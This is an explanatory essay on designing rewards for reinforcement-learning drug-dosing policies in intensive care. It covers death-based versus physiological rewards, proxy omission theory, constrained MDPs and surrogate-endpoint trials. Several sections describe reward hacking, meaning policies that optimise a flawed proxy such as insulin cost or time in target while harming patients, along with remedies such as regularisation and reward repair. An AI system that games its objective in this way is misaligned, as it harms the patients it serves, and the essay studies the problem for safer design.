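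The published reward also has no separate term for death. Under the reward as written, a patient who dies on the second day without delirium earns the same +1 as one who recovers. With a discount factor of 0.99 for each six-hour step, the early death is worth about 0.92 at the start of treatment, and a recovery on day ten is worth 0.67.

The policy shows no sign of exploiting this. It recommended about half the clinicians' average dose for patients who developed delirium, which would probably reduce the risk to the heart. But patients who became delirious had received more of the drug from clinicians than other patients had, perhaps because they were already agitated. The policy may have learned to avoid a dose that was a response to early symptoms rather than their cause.

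Lee and colleagues estimated the policy's return in two ways. A model of future rewards gave the policy 0.39 and clinicians −0.05. Weighted importance sampling reversed the ranking, giving the policy −0.48 and clinicians 0.28. This method reuses the outcomes of real patients and gives more weight to those whose recorded doses the policy would have been likely to choose. So few patients had received such doses that the second estimate was based on the equivalent of about three of the 2,531 ICU admissions. The researchers say the policy needs further evaluation before any prospective study.

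They also suggest that their reward may give too little guidance, because it provides almost no feedback until delirium appears or the stay ends. They propose adding a score for sedation during the stay. Sparse feedback is a worse problem for rewards based on death.

### Why death is hard to learn from

A ten-day stay with hourly dosing contains 240 decisions, and working out which of them was responsible if the patient dies is called the credit-assignment problem. Reinforcement learning handles it by working backwards. It estimates the value of the last state from the final outcome, uses that estimate to judge the state before it, and continues back to the first dose. With enough data, a dose that usually leads to worse states will receive a lower value, but when data are scarce, errors in the later estimates carry over into the earlier ones.

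Learning which doses lead to fewer deaths takes a lot of data. Suppose two doses given to similar patients lead to death rates of 20% and 18%. A randomized trial would need about 6,000 patients on each dose to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If the doses also led to average blood pressures that differed by 5 mmHg over the next hour, and pressure typically varied by 15 mmHg between patients, about 140 patients on each dose would be enough to detect that difference. A program learning from hospital records has to compare many doses in many patient states, without randomization.

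Designers can base the reward on death, the outcome they care about, but each death provides very little information about any single dose. Blood pressure is much more informative about the last dose, but a policy can improve it without helping the patient.

### The case for counting death

The simplest outcome reward counts only whether the patient survives. Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, trained a ventilation policy with a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, based on 90-day or in-hospital mortality. Several sepsis policies have used similar rewards.

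A reward that penalizes death can account for fatal harms that nobody thought to list. If a policy raises the blood pressure of septic patients while damaging their hearts, a reward based on blood pressure will favor it, but a penalty for death can count against it, provided the data include enough deaths from that damage. The penalty misses harms that patients survive, such as delirium or a lasting loss of function.

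Adding short-term rewards to the death term gives the program more to learn from, but someone has to decide how much each part counts. Roggeveen and colleagues tested how much that choice matters in patients with COVID-19. Their short-term rewards were based on blood oxygen and how well the lungs removed carbon dioxide. The final reward included death, discharge destination and the length of the ICU stay, which they used as a rough substitute for later quality of life.

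The researchers trained models under six weightings of the short-term and final parts of the reward, then evaluated each policy under the weightings it had not trained on. Of 138,240 policies, 17,182 performed well at first, but 44% of those were suboptimal under different evaluation weights. A policy can therefore look good mainly because its designers judged it by the weights they had trained it on. The test removes some fragile policies, but one that passes has only done well on the same measurements in different proportions. If it lowers blood pressure by setting the ventilator pressure too high, none of the six weightings penalizes that directly.

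### medR's case against it

*medR* takes the other side. Its reward leaves out death and follows the patient's physiology:

$$r_t=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)-\lambda\,C(a_t)$$

$\Phi$ is a score for how close the patient's readings are to healthy values. Readings count for less as they get older, and the whole score shrinks over time to encourage early recovery. $C$ is a penalty for high doses, with a fixed weight $\lambda$. The policy gets almost no reward when a patient stays stable and gets the difference in $\Phi$ when a patient improves, so it cannot accumulate reward by keeping a patient in the same acceptable condition for weeks.

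A language model chose the readings and wrote 20 candidate rewards for each disease. The researchers judged the candidates partly by mortality, preferring those whose totals were higher for patients who survived with stable organ function. Death therefore influenced the choice of reward, but training never tried to attribute a particular death to particular doses.

The paper also argues that a reward should count only outcomes the policy can control. If a reward penalizes deaths 60 days after discharge, a policy trained on it may treat discharge as harmful. This is a reasonable worry, but a reward that ignores later deaths would count an ICU stay as successful even if the policy sent the patient home too weak to survive. A further objection, that late outcomes introduce hindsight, is weaker. A policy must choose doses using only what clinicians know at the time, but every reward uses information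 from after the dose, even one based on the next hour's blood pressure.

The paper compared its rewards with others on records of 7,501 sepsis patients, 2,168 patients on ventilators and 857 on dialysis. These are estimated scores from weighted importance sampling, where higher is better:

| Policy | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Reward based only on survival | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
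| Reward based only on physiology | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| *medR*, GPT-4 version | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

In sepsis and ventilation, the survival reward did much worse than the other two. In dialysis it did about as well as *medR*, though the confidence intervals are too wide to tell which was better. The older physiological reward nearly matched *medR* in sepsis, so most of the benefit there seems to come from scoring physiology at all.

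The researchers also scored every policy with a reward written by a different language model, DeepSeek-R1. Policies trained on survival did poorly by that model's criteria for good care, but these scores do not count deaths, so they cannot show whether more patients would die under those policies.

The paper's other evidence is that its policies more often matched clinicians' treatment of patients who survived. In sepsis, *medR* matched 27.7% of those decisions, compared with 25.4% for the survival-trained policy. But if tough patients often survive poor care, as the paper argues, then matching the care that survivors received is weak evidence of a good policy.

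Leaving death out of the reward can also make the penalty for treatment dangerous. In the example sepsis reward printed with the paper, a middle dose of drugs that raise blood pressure subtracts 0.125 an hour, or about 1.4 over twelve hours after discounting. $\Phi$ stays between 0 and 1, so no recovery can offset that penalty. By this formula, withholding the drug for those twelve hours scores better even if the patient dies, because death lowers the score only by the amount that the deteriorating readings lower $\Phi$.

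This would be the same mistake that Gottesman and colleagues found in their sepsis policy, which recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients, but here the dose penalty would cause it. *medR*'s training method guards against it by restricting the policy to treatments that clinicians commonly gave to patients in similar states.

### Grading the whole course of an illness

Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, kept death in the reward but relied on it less. They used a language model to grade each sepsis patient's hospital course from 1 to 5, based on the discharge summary. A sudden and possibly avoidable death scored 1, and a death after a long decline that treatment could not reverse scored 2. Survivors scored from 3, for severe lasting damage, to 5, for a good recovery. On a sample of 150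 summaries, the model's grades matched those of three clinicians about as well as the clinicians' grades matched each other.

A second program then learned a reward for each four-hour step, so that better-graded stays would have higher total rewards. These rewards give training more information than whether the patient lived, and they penalize treatment less for deaths that nobody could have prevented. The credit-assignment problem remains, however, because the grade still applies to a whole stay.

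Tan and colleagues compared this reward with three others, one based on survival alone and two that combined survival with physiological scores. They used the same training method and the same 25,370 ICU stays for all four. They then measured how outcomes changed as clinicians' treatment differed more from each policy's recommendations, adjusting for age, other illnesses and several measures of severity.

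Each standard deviation of distance from the new policy was associated with about 62% higher odds of death, practically the same as the increase of about 65% for the survival policy. Agreement with the new policy was more strongly associated with faster recovery from shock and more days without organ support than agreement with the survival policy was. Associations for a random policy were weak or inconsistent.

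This is better evidence than *medR*'s because it uses recorded outcomes and includes a random policy for comparison. The two papers share an author, Mengling Feng, so they are not entirely independent. The study gives little support to the claim that policies learn nothing useful from survival rewards, since the survival policy did as well as any other on mortality. It does suggest that survival alone is a poor guide to the rest of recovery. But the study is observational, and its adjustments may not remove all the confounding. The grades also depend on what doctors wrote down, so a night of low blood pressure that nobody mentioned would not lower them.

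### Does sedation need a death term?

The argument against training on death is stronger for sedation than for sepsis. In the 15 trials that Ceric and colleagues pooled, death rates under lighter and deeper sedation were almost identical. If sedative doses have only a small effect on survival, most of the variation in deaths comes from how sick the patients were, and a death term will mainly teach the program to recognize sick patients. Low blood pressure, slow heart rate and delirium are more promising to score because they are more common than death and doses affect them more directly.

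A reward that counted only those harms would not penalize a policy for a fatal harm that the designers had missed. *medR* keeps mortality as a check to catch such cases. But the check needs as many patients as training on mortality would have needed. With a few hundred test patients, a policy that raised the death rate from 18% to 20% would usually pass.

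## Why can a policy reach its target and still do harm?

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two regimens for sedating patients with propofol, P and Q. These figures are invented:

| Regimen | Time in target sedation range | Patients with low blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| P | 88% | 3% |
| Q | 89% | 15% |

Training on a reward that counts only time in target would select Q. If each infusion lasts 100 hours, 1,000 patients on Q would each spend one more hour at the right level of sedation, and 120 more of them would have low blood pressure. Few clinicians would accept that trade, but the reward does not count low blood pressure, so training would favor Q even if its advantage in time in target were only a hundredth of a percentage point.

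Q gains 1,000 hours in target over P but adds 120 cases of low blood pressure, so a penalty of just over 8.3 hours in target per case would be enough to make P the better choice. But this correction assumes that the reward's omission caused the harm. A penalty for low blood pressure might not help if the drug distorts the measurement, the harm occurs after scoring stops, or the records misrepresent the drug's effects, all of which can also lead a policy to do harm.

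### Four ways to miss a harm

Training on a reward that omits a harm is dangerous when the drug produces the harm and the benefit together, because the reward doesn't penalize the harm. Propofol lowers blood pressure at the same doses that calm the patient, so a search for the doses that calm patients most reliably will tend to find doses that lower their blood pressure. If low blood pressure had nothing to do with sedation, choosing between P and Q on sedation alone would do no damage on average.

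A drug can also change a measurement without changing what the measurement stands for. Suppose the target were a low pain score instead of a level of sedation. P's 88% might all be real relief, while Q's 89% might combine 79% real relief with 10% in which patients were too deeply sedated to report pain or grimace. Q would then relieve less pain than P but earn a higher reward. The lower pain scores that Wojnar-Gruszka and colleagues recorded under deeper sedation may partly reflect this effect. Adding more harms to the reward would not fix this, but designers could treat pain scores from unrousable patients as missing.

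Some harms occur after the scored period. Suppose nobody's blood pressure fell, but more of Q's patients died at home in the three months after discharge. A reward that stops at discharge from the ICU would not count these deaths, however large its penalty for death. Policy B's reward counted deaths up to 30 days after discharge, so it would still leave out those in the second and third months.

Even when the reward counts a harm, the records can understate how often a drug causes it. Suppose Q causes low blood pressure in 3% of sturdy patients and 27% of frail ones. Clinicians know this and give Q only to sturdy patients, so the records show a rate of 3%, the same as for P. If the data do not distinguish frail patients from sturdy ones, Q will appear as safe as P and slightly better at sedation, and the trained policy will give it to everyone. If the two groups are the same size, 15% of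 patients will then develop low blood pressure. The penalty for low blood pressure would be correctly weighted, but the estimate of how often Q causes it would be wrong. Correcting the estimate requires better data on why clinicians chose each dose, or a randomized trial.

These problems can overlap, and several may have been at work in the pain-only sedation study.

### When is leaving something out bound to backfire?

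Omission has the most developed theory of the four. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved that, under certain conditions, pursuing an incomplete objective for long enough always leaves people worse off, whichever goods the objective includes.

The model describes a state of the world by $L$ attributes, $s_1$ to $s_L$, each of which people want more of. A utility function $U(s)$ measures how good the state is overall and rises with every attribute. A state is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute, so once $C(s) = 0$, raising one attribute requires lowering another. A machine is given a proxy objective that depends on only some of the attributes, and it maximizes that proxy.

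If this process settles on a final state, every uncounted attribute will have fallen to its minimum. Suppose one were still above its minimum. The machine could lower it slightly and use the freed budget to increase a counted attribute, which would raise the proxy. The proxy was therefore not yet at its highest value, so the state was not final.

Driving an attribute to its minimum does not by itself prove that anybody is worse off, because that minimum may be tolerable. The main theorem also requires that, for every level of utility $u$, the set of feasible states with utility of at least $u$ be compact. Roughly, this means that going too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Under that condition, pursuing any incomplete objective eventually drives utility below any given level, provided that an uncounted attribute can fall far enough. Without the compactness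 condition, this result does not hold for some incomplete objectives.

For example, suppose a patient's calmness $x$ and circulation $y$ are each scored from 0 to 10. Her true welfare is $x + y$, but the reward counts only $x$. The drug can produce only states with $x^2 + y^2 \le 100$.

| Calm | Circulation | True welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (start) | 8 | 14 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 9 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
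| 10 (end) | 0 | 10 |

At first, raising the reward also helps the patient slightly. At a calm score of 8 she is no better off than at the start, and above 8 she is worse off. The last one-point increase in calm lowers her circulation by 4.4 points. A designer who checked only the early stages would see reward and welfare rising together.

### Does a patient's body meet the conditions?

The shared budget reasonably describes a single sedative given near the limit of what a patient can tolerate, where deeper sedation means lower blood pressure. But patients are often well within that limit. For the 68-year-old woman on propofol, cutting the infusion at 10:00 would have let her blood pressure recover while keeping her sedation in range, without a trade-off. A second drug can also ease the trade-off, though it brings harms of its own. And if no dose affects both the target and a particular harm,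 accepting more of that harm does nothing to help reach the target. Training then rewards neither causing that harm nor preventing it.

The theorem also assumes that more of each attribute is always better, which is false of blood pressure and glucose. Redefining the attribute as closeness to a healthy value solves that, but closeness has a maximum. Most dosing rewards level off in the same way. For example, a RASS score inside the target band earns the maximum reward of 1. The theorem covers only proxies that keep rising, where sacrificing more of something else always increases the proxy. When a reward levels off, a policy near the maximum has less to gain from such sacrifices. However, a policy at 88% time in target can still gain 12 percentage points.

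Complete optimization is the theorem's least fitting assumption here, because offline methods stop short of it by keeping a policy close to clinicians' doses. Such training might stop when the patient in the table is at 7 or at 9, and we can't tell from the theorem which it would be. The theorem also predicts losses without limit, whereas a patient's losses are limited, though only by death.

The theorem is therefore a good reason to worry about harms left out of the reward when they come from the same doses as the benefit, and to worry more as training gets stronger. It cannot predict how much harm a particular policy will do.

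Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyze two remedies, one of which is to hold every attribute the proxy leaves out at its starting value, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. A limit on low blood pressure does something similar for a single harm that designers have named, but holding all the omitted attributes constant would require measuring every one of them.

The other remedy is to keep revising the objective. At each stage, the designer calculates how much utility each attribute adds per unit of the budget it uses:

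$$\text{sensitivity of attribute } i = \frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

In the two-attribute example these are $1/(2x)$ for calm and $1/(2y)$ for circulation. They start at 0.083 and 0.063, so counting only calm is the right choice at first. They become equal when both attributes reach 7.1, which is when the designer should stop. The guarantee holds only if the machine doesn't waste the budget and changes the state slowly enough for people to revise the objective in time. If the machine might waste the budget, the best worst-case strategy is to switch it off immediately. Blood pressure can fall within minutes of a dose change, so a committee that reviews a reward every few months would be too slow to revise it in time.

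### Insulin for simulated patients

Researchers have tested incomplete rewards on a type 1 diabetes simulator that extends one approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. The policy receives a virtual patient's glucose reading every five minutes and sets the insulin dose. It learns by trying doses itself, so clinicians' past choices cannot distort what it learns, and the experiments isolate the effect of the reward.

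Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained policies on nine flawed rewards in four settings, including traffic control and pandemic restrictions. They varied the size of the neural networks, among other things, to see whether more capable policies exploited the flaws more. For five of the nine rewards, performance on the researchers' true objective got worse. This happened even where the flawed reward and the true objective remained strongly correlated.

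In their insulin test, the researchers based the reward on a measure of the risk of dangerously low glucose. The true objective was to minimize the expected cost of insulin and hospital visits, from the viewpoint of a patient who cannot afford the safest treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk further but gave more insulin, which made them more expensive overall at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. One avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units at those prices, so the larger networks must have used more than that many extra units for each visit they prevented.

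Many people would still choose the larger network's treatment because it was safer. The experiment is good evidence that a policy will neglect a burden left out of its reward, but the result counts as a failure only because the researchers made cost the true objective.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used the same simulator with the roles reversed. Their reward prioritized saving money on insulin, and the true objective was the patient's health. They compared the results with a base policy that imitated a conventional insulin controller. These are median health scores from five training runs, in thousands, where closer to zero is better:

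| Policy | Health score |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on cost alone | −599.0 |
| Trained on cost, with doses kept close to the base policy's | −74.8 |
| Trained on cost, with states and doses kept close to the base policy's | −47.6 |
| Trained on health itself | −43.4 |

Training on cost alone made the score about eight times worse than the base policy's. Cost had looked like a reasonable guide to health because the two were correlated under the base policy. The correlation probably arose because high glucose calls for more insulin, which makes risky hours expensive. It broke down once training began to cut insulin just to lower cost. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as optimizing a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a base policy, but ending up with a policy that does worse than the base policy on the true reward.

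The two middle rows in the table show the effect of regularization, a penalty for departing from the base policy. Penalizing unusual doses prevented the disaster but did not improve on the base policy. A policy can give slightly less insulin than usual at every reading, so no single dose looks odd, and still let glucose drift far outside the healthy range over many hours. The more successful penalty also compares the states patients end up in. It closed about 86% of the gap between the base policy and one trained directly on health, even though the reward still favored saving money.

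Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a guarantee for this second kind of penalty. Let $R$ be the true reward, $\tilde R$ the proxy, $\pi_0$ the base policy and $r$ the correlation between the two rewards under $\pi_0$. Then

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $J$ is the average discounted reward per step, and each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a reward under the base policy. $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's mix of states and doses has moved from the old one. Suppose the proxy improves by 0.4 standard deviations and $\chi^2$ is 0.25. If the correlation between the proxy and true rewards is 0.8, the true reward must improve by at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8, or 0.125 standard deviations. If the correlation is 0.5, the right-hand side is negative, so the true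 reward could have fallen.

This approach is attractive for dosing because nobody has to list the harms in advance. If patients stay in states that are common under current practice, many unforeseen harms should stay about as common as they are now. The policy will also repeat the harms of current practice. The results also raise doubts about methods that only keep each dose near the clinicians' dose, as Romero-Hernández and Camara's did, because small departures can add up. However, Laidlaw and colleagues did not test offline training, so it is uncertain how far the finding carries over.

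The strength of the penalty is hard to choose in practice. The score of −47.6 comes from the best of seven settings, and the researchers needed the true reward to know which was best. Only three of the seven beat the base policy. The weakest penalty scored −164.0 and the strongest −113.3, even though a very strong penalty should reproduce the base policy. The theory offers a formula for the right strength, but it depends on the correlation $r$, which designers could estimate for a harm they already measure but not for one nobody has thought of.

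### Repairing the reward

Instead of restraining the policy, designers can try to correct the reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a flawed reward and learn a correction from comparisons between courses of treatment:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

Here $s$ is the patient's state, $a$ the dose, $s'$ the next state and $g$ the correction, which starts at zero. Each round begins by training a policy on the current reward. A judge then compares courses of treatment under this policy with courses under a reference policy and picks the better of each pair. A neural network learns a new $g$ that fits these choices for the next round.

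Many corrections could fit the same choices, so the method uses two preferences to choose among them. If the original reward ranked a pair of courses correctly, the corrections to both should stay small. If it ranked them wrongly, the correction should lower the worse course's score rather than raise the better one's. In a simple grid-world test without this rule, the repaired reward overvalued whatever the reference policy did, and the new policies stopped exploring better options.

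In the insulin test, the original reward again prioritized low cost, while the true objective was health. The repaired reward led to better health scores than every alternative tested, including learning a reward from scratch and using penalties like those of Laidlaw and colleagues. The reference policy was weak because it had learned from only a few expert demonstrations. This limits methods that must stay close to the reference policy, but the repair method uses it only for comparison. The repair method worked about as well even with a randomly initialized reference policy.

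A program, not a clinician, judged these comparisons. It chose at random but was more likely to pick the course that the true reward scored as healthier. Each round in the insulin test used 1,521 comparisons, mostly of stretches lasting almost a week. The researchers acknowledge that asking experts for so many judgments would be prohibitively expensive. A human judge would also miss harms that do not appear in a glucose chart, and the repaired reward would then omit them too.

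Each round also requires running the policy that the flawed reward produced, to see what goes wrong. This harms no one in a simulator, but in a hospital the early rounds would expose patients to the harms that the method is supposed to remove. The repair also may not last. When the researchers trained insulin policies on the repaired reward for much longer than they had during the repair, health scores eventually deteriorated. This fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, in which stronger optimization exposes flaws that weaker optimization does not.

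### Two trials in which better numbers came with more deaths

Doctors learned to distrust targets like these long before anyone trained a dosing policy. A surrogate is a measurement doctors use in place of an outcome they care about, much as designers use a proxy reward. In two large trials, treatment improved the surrogate, but more patients died.

People who have premature heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and some drugs suppress those beats. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes CAST, which tested whether suppressing them would improve survival. Each patient first tried the drugs, and only those whose premature beats responded could be randomized to a drug or a placebo. A reward based on premature beats would therefore have scored the treatment as a success in nearly everyone who entered the trial.

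After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, according to a summary of the final results in Journal Watch (1991). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, but 43 patients taking them died this way, compared with 16 on placebo.

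Extra heartbeats were probably more a sign of a damaged heart than a cause of death, so removing them left the damage in place, and the drugs added a new danger. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the excess deaths to scar tissue and to poor blood supply that persisted after the heart attack. A policy trained on hospital records could make the same mistake by treating a predictor of death as a cause.

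The second trial, NICE-SUGAR, tested blood glucose targets in intensive care. An earlier trial at a Belgian hospital had found fewer deaths when staff used insulin to keep glucose at normal levels. NICE-SUGAR, published in 2009, compared a tight target of 81 to 108 mg/dL with a looser one of 180 or below in 6,104 patients. Staff lowered average glucose to 115 in the tight group, slightly above the target range, compared with 144 in the other group. By day 90, 27.5% of the tight group had died, compared with 24.9% of the other group. Severe low glucose affected 6.8% of the tight group and 0.5% of the other group.

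The low readings may have caused some of those deaths, but the trial could not show how many. Either way, a reward for near-normal glucose would have favored the group with more deaths. The insulin reward of Desman and colleagues avoids this error by giving a reading of 115 a score of −0.23 and a reading of 144 the maximum of 0.2.

These trials show that a surrogate can mislead careful doctors, but they did not directly test learned policies. People chose both treatments in advance, and no program searched thousands of dosing rules for the one with the best surrogate results. Such a search could make the problem worse, because it favors any dose that improves the surrogate, even by harmful means. But a learned policy can also respond to each patient. One that lowered insulin as glucose fell might avoid much of the severe low glucose in NICE-SUGAR.

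The two trials are famous because they went wrong, so they don't show how often surrogates fail. Many surrogates are reliable. For example, drugs that lower high blood pressure do prevent strokes. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that CAST's patients were an unusually high-risk group who had all had heart attacks, and that doctors wrongly extended its result to heart conditions the trial never studied.

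The largest difference is that both trials randomized patients, so researchers could attribute the extra deaths to the treatment. They cannot do that in studies of dosing policies based on old records. If a learned policy caused one extra death for every 38 patients, as tight glucose control did in NICE-SUGAR, its designers could easily mistake those deaths for the effects of illness.

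## What changes when harm is a separate cost with a limit?

Under a fixed penalty, like the one on deaths in policy B's reward, a large enough benefit can offset any harm. With a limit, designers decide how much harm they will accept, and training aims to find the policy with the highest reward among those within the limit, so better sedation can't make up for exceeding it.

The formal version of this problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), and the standard work on it is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. A CMDP has the same states, doses, transitions and reward as an ordinary dosing problem. It adds a cost $c$, which measures harm at each step (for example, 1 for an hour of low blood pressure and 0 for any other hour), and a limit $d$ on the expected total cost. If $J_r(\pi)$ is a policy's expected return and $J_c(\pi)$ is its expected total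 cost, the problem is

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d$$

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) can have several costs, each with its own limit, so fewer cases of delirium cannot make up for exceeding the limit on low blood pressure. Designers still have to choose the costs and limits.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) discounts costs in the same way as rewards. A policy could then meet the limit by causing harm late in a long stay, when harm counts for little. The experiments in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) avoid this problem by leaving costs undiscounted.

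### Three infusion rates

Suppose a hospital is choosing among three propofol infusion rates. These figures are invented:

| Rate | Time in target sedation range | Patients with low blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 2% |
| Medium | 80% | 8% |
| High | 90% | 30% |

With a penalty, each rate's score is its time in target minus a weight λ times its percentage of patients with low blood pressure. Moving from the medium to the high rate adds 10 points to time in target and 22 points to the percentage with low blood pressure, so the high rate scores highest only if λ is below 10/22, or about 0.45. Moving from low to medium adds 20 points and 6 points respectively, so the medium rate scores highest for λ between 0.45 and 20/6, or about 3.33, and the low rate scores highest above that.

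Suppose the hospital will accept low blood pressure in at most 5% of patients. A weight of 3.3 leads to low blood pressure in 8% of patients and a weight of 3.4 in 2%, and no weight makes a policy that reaches exactly 5% the single best choice. The best policy under the limit gives the medium rate to a random half of patients and the low rate to the rest. On average, 5% of patients then have low blood pressure, and patients spend 70% of their time in target. A mix of the low and high rates could also meet the limit, but patients would spend only 63% of their time in target.

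Clinicians may object to choosing a patient's dose by coin toss. The hospital could give everyone the low rate, which would lower time in target by 10 points, or test a rate between low and medium.

### How training finds the weight

Most methods for solving a CMDP combine the reward, cost and limit in one expression, called the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_c(\pi)-d),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

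We can picture an opponent who sees the policy and then picks the Lagrange multiplier λ to make $L$ as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can lower $L$ without bound by raising λ. If the policy meets the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves just the reward. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest reward within the limit, which solves the original problem.

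In practice, training reverses the order by fixing λ, improving the policy and then adjusting λ. While λ is fixed, the limit is a constant that has no effect on which policy is best, so the first step is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r-\lambda c$. For the second step, the slope of $L$ with respect to λ is $-(J_c-d)$. Moving downhill gives

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_c-d)\bigr)$$

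where η is a step size. The weight rises while there is too much harm and falls when there is room to spare. Researchers still use this update. For example, *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds it to a training method widely used for language models.

Here is the update applied to the three infusion rates, starting from λ = 0 with η = 0.05. In each round, training picks the rate with the highest score:

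| Round | λ | Rate chosen | Low blood pressure | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | High | 30% | +1.25 |
| 2 | 1.25 | Medium | 8% | +0.15 |
| 3 | 1.40 | Medium | 8% | +0.15 |
| … | … | Medium | 8% | +0.15 |
| 15 | 3.20 | Medium | 8% | +0.15 |
| 16 | 3.35 | Low | 2% | −0.15 |
| 17 | 3.20 | Medium | 8% | +0.15 |
| 18 | 3.35 | Low | 2% | −0.15 |

From round 15, λ moves back and forth across 3.33 and the policy alternates between medium and low. Over many rounds this averages 5% low blood pressure and 70% time in target, the same as the best mix. But each round produces only one of the two policies, so a designer who stops after round 17 gets one that breaks the limit, and a designer who stops after round 18 gets one that loses 10 points of time in target. The first 15 rounds also average 9.5% low blood pressure, which would matter if the training patients were real.

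Reversing the order does not change the best achievable value. At λ = 3.33, the low and medium rates both score 53.3, and adding back λ times the limit (16.7) gives 70, the same as the constrained optimum. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proved that the two values match if at least one policy meets the limit with room to spare. If even the low rate caused low blood pressure in 6% of patients, no policy would meet the 5% limit and λ would rise forever. The two values can also differ if a policy has to meet the limit under many possible models of how patients respond, according to *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025).

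Even the right λ may not identify the right policy. At 3.33, every mix of low and medium has the same score, including one that gives everyone the medium rate. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes two solutions. One is to average the policies from many rounds, which is hard to do with neural networks. The other is to keep updating λ while the policy is in use, so that the policy keeps switching and meets the limit over time. In the paper's test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and all 100 runs met these requirements. In a hospital, the second solution would make a patient's dose depend partly on how many earlier patients had low blood pressure.

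### When a penalty and a limit give the same policy

If the hospital set its limit at 8%, the best policy would give everyone the medium rate, as it would under any fixed weight between 0.45 and 3.33. With a limit of 30% or more, the best policy would be the same as with no penalty. As Calvo-Fullana and colleagues explain, a penalty set at the final λ gives the same policy as the limit whenever only one policy is best at that weight. A single best policy is common if the infusion rate can take any value and each increase brings less benefit and more harm than the last.

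Even then, designers need different knowledge for each method. To choose a weight that leads to 5% low blood pressure, they have to know in advance how each rate affects both sedation and blood pressure. The same weight may not suit a different group of patients.

Suppose frail patients have low blood pressure twice as often as the first group, at 4%, 16% and 60% on the three rates. With a fixed weight of 1, the scores are 56, 64 and 30, so training still picks the medium rate, and 16% of frail patients have low blood pressure. With a limit of 5%, training on frail patients would give only one in twelve the medium rate. Low blood pressure would stay at 5%, and time in target would fall to 62%. This works only if training measures low blood pressure in frail patients, because the half-and-half policy from the first group would cause it in 10% of them.

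Unlike a penalty, a limit does not encourage a policy to reduce harm further once the policy has met it. In the simpler tests by Achiam and colleagues, the trained policies caused almost exactly as much harm as the limit allowed. Designers can also keep a small penalty in the reward, so that training still favors avoiding harm when doing so sacrifices little benefit.

The final λ is also a useful check on the limit. A value of 3.33 means that raising the limit from 5% to 6% would add 3.33 points of time in target. If clinicians think that gain is far too small to justify the extra harm, the 5% limit is probably already too loose.

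### Training a neural network with a limit

A neural network has too many adjustable values for training to find the best policy at each λ, so it takes a small step and then updates λ. A common method is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which discourages large changes in a single update. The version with a Lagrange multiplier that Stooke and colleagues describe repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in a simulator and record rewards and costs.
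2. Compare the average total cost with the limit, and update λ.
3. Update two critics, one that estimates future rewards and one that estimates future costs.
4. Adjust the policy to increase $(J_r-\lambda J_c)/(1+\lambda)$.

Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the adjustments from becoming too large when λ is high. Separate critics help because λ can change quickly, and a critic trained on the combined value $r-\lambda c$ would be out of date after each change.

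Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, use a single critic for the combined value and deal with this problem by updating λ more slowly than the policy, and the policy more slowly than the critic. The critic works with a discounted cost, but the method updates λ using the harm that designers want to limit, such as the average cost or the probability of a crash. They proved that this leads to a policy within the limit, assuming that training cannot get stuck at a policy that exceeds the limit and whose cost no small change can reduce.

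The method was tested on six simulated robots, with a limit of 25% on average motor force. It met the limit on three and narrowly missed on the others, with a worst result of 26.7%. A fixed penalty weight of 0.1 met the limit on four robots but left one of them, HalfCheetah, with almost no reward. With the learned weight, HalfCheetah earned a reward of 1,547 at 26.7% force. Walker had met the limit with no penalty, and with the learned weight it earned less than a fifth of the reward it had earned without one.

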